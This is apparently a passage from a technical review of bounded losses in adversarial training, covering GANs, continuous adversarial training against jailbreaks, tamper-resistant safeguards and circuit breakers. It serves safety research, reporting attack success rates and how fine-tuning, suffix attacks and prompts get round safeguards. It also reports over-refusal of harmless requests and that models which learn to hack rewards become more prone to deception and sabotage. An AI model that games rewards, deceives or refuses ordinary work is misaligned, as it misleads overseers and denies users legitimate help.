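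Hacking a pass-or-fail reward can also affect behaviour outside programming. The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* describes a 2025 Anthropic experiment in which researchers gave a model hints about manipulating rewards and then trained it in real programming environments. Models that learned to hack their rewards also became more prone to deception and sabotage. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026) is a follow-up study from the UK AI Security Institute. It included experiments with prompts meant to stop reward hacking from leading to broader misalignment. Misalignment was rare in these experiments and the error bars were wide, so Golechha and colleagues caution against drawing strong conclusions from them.

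## Adversarial training and losses that oppose each other

In adversarial training, one side's score is its opponent's loss, whereas a policy that hacks a reward exploits errors in a fixed scoring model. That side can often raise the loss without making the opponent any worse at its task. Suppose a model chooses between two tokens and gives the wrong one a logit 2 higher than the right one. Its cross-entropy loss on the right token is 2.1. Multiplying both logits by 10 raises the loss to 20, although the model would still pick the same token.

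Averaging an unbounded loss can also make a weak defence score higher than a strong one. Suppose a developer wants to stop an attacker from retraining a model, and measures success by the attacker's average loss over four training steps. If the losses are 100, 2, 2 and 2, the average is 26.5, although the attacker has recovered by the second step. If the loss is 8 at every step, the attacker never recovers, but the average is only 8. Capping each loss at 12 changes the averages to 4.5 and 8, so the better defence scores higher.

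### The generator's loss in a GAN

The best-known example of opposing losses is the generative adversarial network (GAN), which Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues introduced in *Generative Adversarial Networks* (2014). One network, the generator, turns random numbers into artificial samples, such as images. The other, the discriminator, estimates the probability $D$ that a sample is real. In the original version, the discriminator minimises a cross-entropy loss, and the generator is trained to increase that loss by minimising $\log(1-D)$ on its own samples. The generator's loss has no lower bound, since it goes to minus infinity as $D$ approaches 1.

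In practice, the original loss caused trouble when $D$ was close to 0. The table gives the size of the gradient with respect to the discriminator's logit for this loss and for its replacement, $-\log D$.

| Probability that the sample is real | Push from $\log(1-D)$ | Push from $-\log D$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.01 |

Early in training the samples are poor and the discriminator rejects them confidently, so the original loss gives the generator almost no gradient. GAN researchers therefore call it the saturating loss and its replacement the non-saturating loss. The reverse holds when the discriminator confidently accepts the samples, because the non-saturating loss then has the weaker gradient. Goodfellow's *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) explains that the replacement flips the target in the discriminator's loss instead of the sign. The generator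 then minimises its own error, which cannot fall below zero, instead of maximising the discriminator's error.

Both losses have the same fixed point, so the change affects whether training reaches it. The change mattered a great deal in practice. The code for the original paper's published experiments used the non-saturating loss, as *Many Paths to Equilibrium* (2017) points out. *Score-of-Mixture Training* (2025) generalises this loss to $\log(\tau + \frac{1-D}{D})$, which is bounded below by $\log\tau$ when $\tau > 0$ and has no lower bound when $\tau = 0$.

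*A Review on Generative Adversarial Networks* (2020) objects that the replacement has unstable gradients and contradicts itself. Against the best possible discriminator, it pulls the generated distribution towards the real one with a KL divergence and pushes it away with twice the Jensen–Shannon divergence. This contradiction doesn't change the goal, because the first term minus the second equals twice the KL divergence from the average of the two distributions to the real one, which is zero only when the generated and real distributions match.

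### Towards a refusal and away from a harmful answer

In the continuous adversarial training of Xhonneux and colleagues, known as CAT, an attacker alters a prompt's embeddings by $\delta$ to make a harmful answer $y_h$ more likely. The defender minimises

$$-\tfrac12 \log \pi(y_s \mid x+\delta) + \tfrac12 \log \pi(y_h \mid x+\delta) - \log \pi(y_u \mid x_u),$$

where $y_s$ is the refusal and $(x_u, y_u)$ is an ordinary question with its answer. Each batch has seven ordinary examples for every harmful one. An earlier method, R2D2, searched for attacks in actual text, which took at least 299 times as much computation over a whole run.

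Only the middle term, the away term, has no lower bound. In preliminary runs it tended to dominate the others, and the models with the most extreme away losses stopped answering harmless requests. Xhonneux and colleagues saw similar problems with the toward term, so they gave both terms a cut-off, 0.5 for the toward loss and −5 for the away loss (−7.5 for Llama-2-7B). If these losses are averages per token, as is usual, the toward term reaches its cut-off when a typical token of the refusal has a probability of 0.61, and the away term reaches −5 when a typical token of the harmful answer has fallen to 0.0067.

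These cut-offs don't quite switch the terms off. Past a threshold $c$, a loss $\ell$ becomes $0.999c + 0.001\ell$, which keeps 0.1 per cent of the slope. The away term therefore still has no floor, although lowering it by one more point would require the log-probability to fall by another 1,000. (The formula in the paper has its inequality the wrong way round and would weaken each term *before* the threshold. The appendix describes clamping values below it, which is presumably what the code does.)

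Xhonneux and colleagues also tried an away term with a true floor, the unlikelihood loss $-\log(1-p)$. It did considerably worse, and they could not find a model trained with it that was both robust and useful. This is likely because its push weakens as $p$ falls, and $p$ is small to begin with for long answers. A 20-token answer whose tokens each have a probability of 0.5 has a $p$ of about one in a million. The cut-off instead keeps the push at full strength until the threshold is reached.

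R2D2 used the unlikelihood loss, which bounds the away term, but the resulting model still refused far too often. It answered only 42.5 per cent of 40 harmless requests worded as commands, and it refused "Tell me a story". Bounding the away term does not stop the toward term from making refusal the default.

### What relaxing the cut-offs changed

Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, applied CAT to six models and found that the original cut-offs made the models much less useful. They measured usefulness by how often a judge model preferred a model's answer to that of Davinci003, an older OpenAI model, with a correction for length. They relaxed the toward cut-off to 1.0 and the away cut-off to −3.0, which correspond to typical token probabilities of 0.37 and 0.05.

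| Win rate (%) | Before training | Cut-offs 0.5 and −5.0 | Cut-offs 1.0 and −3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 76.9 | 23.6 | 36.7 |
| Mistral-7B | 91.0 | 12.1 | 15.8 |
| Llama-2-7B | 86.7 | 67.7 | 67.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 86.0 | 52.5 | 45.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 91.1 | 71.1 | 77.1 |
| Gemma-2B | 64.0 | 38.9 | 41.8 |

Relaxing the cut-offs helped four models, Vicuna most of all, but made no difference to Llama-2 and hurt Llama-3.1. The average rose from 44 to 47 per cent, compared with 83 per cent before training, so the exact cut-offs account for little of the drop. Fu and Wang relaxed both cut-offs at once, so it is unclear whether the gains came from the away term or the toward term.

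The paper reports robustness only for the relaxed cut-offs. With these, attacks that append an optimised suffix to the request succeeded 12.6 per cent of the time on Vicuna, down from 84.6, and 23.6 per cent on Llama-2, down from 41.0. Without the same figures for the original cut-offs, we can't tell whether relaxing them reduced protection in exchange for usefulness.

The paper's own addition to CAT, a penalty on embedding matrices that stretch some directions much more than others, had larger but mixed effects. Vicuna's win rate rose from 37 to 65 per cent with slightly weaker robustness, while Llama-3.1's fell from 46 to 30 per cent. These runs also used a lower weight on the adversarial terms, 0.1 instead of 0.5, which may explain part of Vicuna's recovery.

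### A target margin in place of cut-offs

Xhonneux and colleagues built a second method, CAPO, on the squared loss of IPO. It minimises $(m - \frac{1}{2\beta})^2$, with the margin

$$m = \log\frac{\pi(y_s \mid x+\delta)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_s \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_h \mid x+\delta)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_h \mid x)}.$$

In CAPO, the reference model receives the prompt without the attack, because attacking both models made training unstable in experiments with DPO. At $\beta = 0.25$ the target margin is 2, which means that the odds of the refusal against the harmful answer under attack must be about 7 times those in the original model without an attack. CAPO doesn't use cut-offs or ordinary questions and answers.

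The next table compares CAT and CAPO on the two models that received both. Each success rate comes from 40 prompts, so one prompt changes the rate by 2.5 percentage points.

| Model and training | MT-Bench | Harmless requests answered (%) | Suffix attacks (%) | Rewording by another model (%) | Many examples in the prompt (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini | 8.14 | 97.5 | 25 | 40 | 85 |
| Phi-3-Mini, CAT | 7.39 | 65 | 5 | 40 | 0 |
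| Phi-3-Mini, CAPO | 7.53 | 90 | 0 | 0 | 17.5 |
| Gemma-2B | 5.76 | 100 | 70 | 27.5 | 42 |
| Gemma-2B, CAT | 4.64 | 100 | 5 | 15 | 0 |
| Gemma-2B, CAPO | 4.58 | 100 | 17.5 | 12.5 | 0 |

On Phi-3-Mini, CAPO kept more of the model's willingness to answer than CAT did and resisted most attacks better. On Gemma, the two methods were about even. CAPO trained for 20 passes through its data and CAT for 5, among other differences, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the loss.

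Xhonneux and colleagues explain that the IPO loss needs no ordinary data because it implicitly keeps the model close to its original distribution. That can only be part of the reason, because IPO does not constrain the probabilities of all other answers. Its modest target probably matters too, since the loss stops pushing on both answers once the model reaches that target.

The position of the target, and so of the bound, determines how much usefulness the model loses in exchange for robustness. On Gemma, raising $\beta$ from near zero to 0.5 brought the target closer and increased MMLU accuracy from about 25 per cent, which is chance level, to 38 per cent. It also reduced the loss of the suffix attack from 6.1 to 0.8, which means that the attack became much easier. It is unknown whether an early checkpoint from a run with a distant target would offer the same trade-off.

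The bounded loss gives no protection by itself. When Xhonneux and colleagues trained with IPO or NPO but left out the attacks on the embeddings, the success rate of suffix attacks changed by at most one prompt in 40. Robustness came from training against the simulated attacker, but an attacker free to change the embeddings by any amount still broke every model.

### Safeguards against retraining

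Anyone who downloads a model's weights can retrain it, and refusals usually disappear within a few steps of fine-tuning. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, put that kind of attacker inside the training process. Their method, TAR, starts from a model that already has an ordinary safeguard. At each of 750 steps, it fine-tunes temporary copies of the model on hazardous text for 64 steps and measures a tamper-resistance loss $L_{\text{TR}}$ at several points along the way. It then applies the gradients from those points to the original weights, as if the attack had merely added a fixed amount to them. The full objective is

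$$\min_\theta\; \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{attack}}\big[L_{\text{TR}}(\text{attack}(\theta))\big] + L_{\text{retain}}(\theta).$$

The obvious choice for $L_{\text{TR}}$ is the attacker's own cross-entropy with the sign flipped, which earlier work had used. Tamirisa and colleagues found that it can make training diverge, and that the defender learns to inflate the attacker's loss only at the start. In their plots, the attacker's loss jumped at the first fine-tuning step and then quickly fell back. (Elsewhere they describe the jump as lasting for the first few steps.)

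The training instead maximises the entropy of the attacked model's predictions, using the loss $L_{\text{TR}} = -H$. Llama-3's vocabulary has 128,256 tokens, so at maximum entropy the attacker's cross-entropy is 11.76 on any text. During training, this loss came to hold the attacker back at every simulated step.

Both losses in this comparison were bounded, because the cross-entropy was clamped, so a bound alone does not explain why entropy worked better. In the four-step example earlier in this section, a cap made the better defence score higher, but here it was not enough to make training find that defence. The losses also reward different outputs, since a model can have a high cross-entropy by confidently predicting any wrong token, whereas its entropy is highest only when it gives every token the same probability. Tamirisa and colleagues argue that high entropy makes it harder for cross-entropy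 to fall, but they did not test why the clamped loss failed.

### Lost knowledge or an obstacle to training

These are the results for hazardous biology, averaged over 26 fine-tuning attacks on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Guessing scores 25 per cent.

| Training | General knowledge (%) | Hazardous questions before attack (%) | After attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.3 | 70.5 | 70.5 |
| Maximum entropy, no simulated attacks | 65.0 | 33.2 | 65.8 |
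| Initial safeguard only | 59.7 | 27.3 | 61.6 |
| TAR | 54.7 | 28.1 | 35.2 |

Maximising entropy on the unattacked model gave almost no lasting protection. The same kind of loss worked when TAR applied it to models under attack, but it lowered general knowledge scores by 12.6 points.

TAR changed what the model learned. Training simulated attacks of 64 steps, but the protection carried over to attacks of 500 steps, including attacks that used text from a source not used in training. In one attack of 1,000 steps, the attacker's loss never fell below 7. The clamp on the cross-entropy already guarded against divergence, so more stable training can't explain the difference between the two losses.

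However, the training seems to have made the model resistant to fine-tuning more than it removed knowledge. When Tamirisa and colleagues left one type of attack out of the simulations, attacks of that type brought accuracy on the hazardous questions back to 58.7 per cent, compared with 29.7 per cent when that type was included. Most of the knowledge was probably still in the weights, since 500 steps of fine-tuning are unlikely to teach that much from scratch. The resistance also lasted longer when the simulated attacks were longer.

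A side effect supports the same conclusion. Whenever a TAR model still scored low on hazardous questions after an attack, its general knowledge was also low. Training on biology text shouldn't ruin a model that simply knows no biology. Fine-tuning doesn't always ruin these models, either. Training on economics text raised accuracy in economics from 59.7 to 64.7 per cent and left the safeguard in place.

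Later tests showed that the protection was less durable than it first seemed. Qi, Wei and colleagues found in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) that robustness after 1,000 steps depended on the order of the attacker's data. Tamirisa and colleagues confirmed this and traced their earlier results to a software bug that made the test attacks reuse data orders from training. After they fixed the bug, the protection held for 500 steps in all five repeats but became unreliable after that. Qi and colleagues also found that prompts alone could bypass the original safeguard. Hazardous text in the retain data caused this weakness, which disappeared after Tamirisa and colleagues cleaned the data and retrained.

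Qi and colleagues caution against relying too heavily on such safeguards in their current state. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about TAR and several other defences, using attacks some of which involve no fine-tuning.

TAR was much less effective at protecting refusals than at blocking knowledge. For refusals, $L_{\text{TR}}$ was the DPO loss, which is lower when the attacked model more strongly prefers a refusal to a harmful answer. By the end of training, the simulated attacks almost never reversed that preference. But after real fine-tuning attacks, harmful requests still succeeded 63.9 per cent of the time, compared with 72.5 per cent for the ordinary model. Before any fine-tuning, they succeeded more often on the TAR model (31.4 per cent) than on the ordinary model (14.7 per cent).

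### Circuit breakers

Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, avoid the attacker altogether and change the model's internal representations of harmful text. Their loss compares the representation $h$ in the model under training with the representation $h_0$ of the same text in the original model:

$$\max\!\left(0,\ \frac{h \cdot h_0}{\|h\|\,\|h_0\|}\right).$$

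The fraction is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when the two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. A retain term keeps the representations of harmless text unchanged. Its weight grows from zero during training, while the weight of the circuit-breaker term falls by half.

Cosine similarity can't go below −1, so this loss would have a floor even without the cut-off. The cut-off changes the target of training. Without it, training would push the representation toward $-h_0$, which holds exactly the same information as $h_0$ with the sign reversed. With the cut-off at zero, the loss reaches its minimum as soon as the two vectors are orthogonal. This doesn't guarantee that the information is gone, because rotating every harmful representation by 90 degrees in a consistent way could bring the loss to zero, and later layers could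 in principle learn to rotate them back.

The loss also doesn't depend on the length of $h$, and nothing else in training controls it. Zou and colleagues noticed that the length often increased dramatically once the circuit breakers took effect. This may be because the gradient of the cosine is always at right angles to $h$, and a step at right angles to a vector makes it longer.

Circuit breakers did very well against attacks on prompts and internal activations. The table averages success rates over plain harmful requests and nine kinds of attack.

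| Model | Attack success (%) | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 76.7 | 7.60 |
| Mistral-7B, R2D2 | 31.7 | 6.00 |
| Mistral-7B, circuit breakers | 9.8 | 7.53 |
| Llama-3-8B | 38.1 | 8.05 |
| Llama-3-8B, circuit breakers | 3.8 | 8.00 |

The drawback was that refusals of ordinary user requests rose from 2.0 to 3.4 per cent for Mistral and from 2.2 to 6.2 per cent for Llama-3.

In the ablations, Zou and colleagues replaced the cosine with distances to random vectors, all of which have a floor at zero. Training failed to converge when the target was one fixed random vector, as in RMU. It also failed with a new random vector at each step if the vectors were centred on zero, but it worked if all their entries were positive. So a floor alone was not enough. These runs varied the target and not the cut-off, so they don't show how much stopping at zero contributes. Zou and colleagues also removed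 examples of refusals from the retain set, which made the model more robust and less capable.

A simpler method came close to matching circuit breakers without altering the model. Zou and colleagues trained a small classifier to read the original model's activations and stop the answer when the activations looked harmful. Over five test conditions, attacks on Mistral succeeded 14.3 per cent of the time with the classifier and 11.2 per cent with circuit breakers. For Llama-3, the rates were 6.8 and 3.1 per cent. However, the attacks did not target the classifier, so these results make it look more robust than it is.

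*Improving Large Language Model Safety with Contrastive Representation Learning* (2025) rewrites the circuit-breaker loss as a triplet loss, which stops pushing representations apart once they are separated by a set margin. It shows that RepBend, a similar defence, uses the same kind of loss with an arbitrarily large margin if its KL term is left out. Because a margin that large never cuts off the loss, RepBend's loss keeps falling toward minus infinity unless a developer stops the training.

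Fine-tuning removed the circuit breakers almost completely. Tamirisa and colleagues took a Llama-3 model that already had circuit breakers and fine-tuned it on 541 harmful conversations, using five different settings. The average success rate of harmful requests rose from 1.4 to 84.8 per cent, higher than the 72.5 per cent for the ordinary model after the same fine-tuning. The cut-off had given the original training a definite place to stop, but the model could still produce harmful answers after a little more training.
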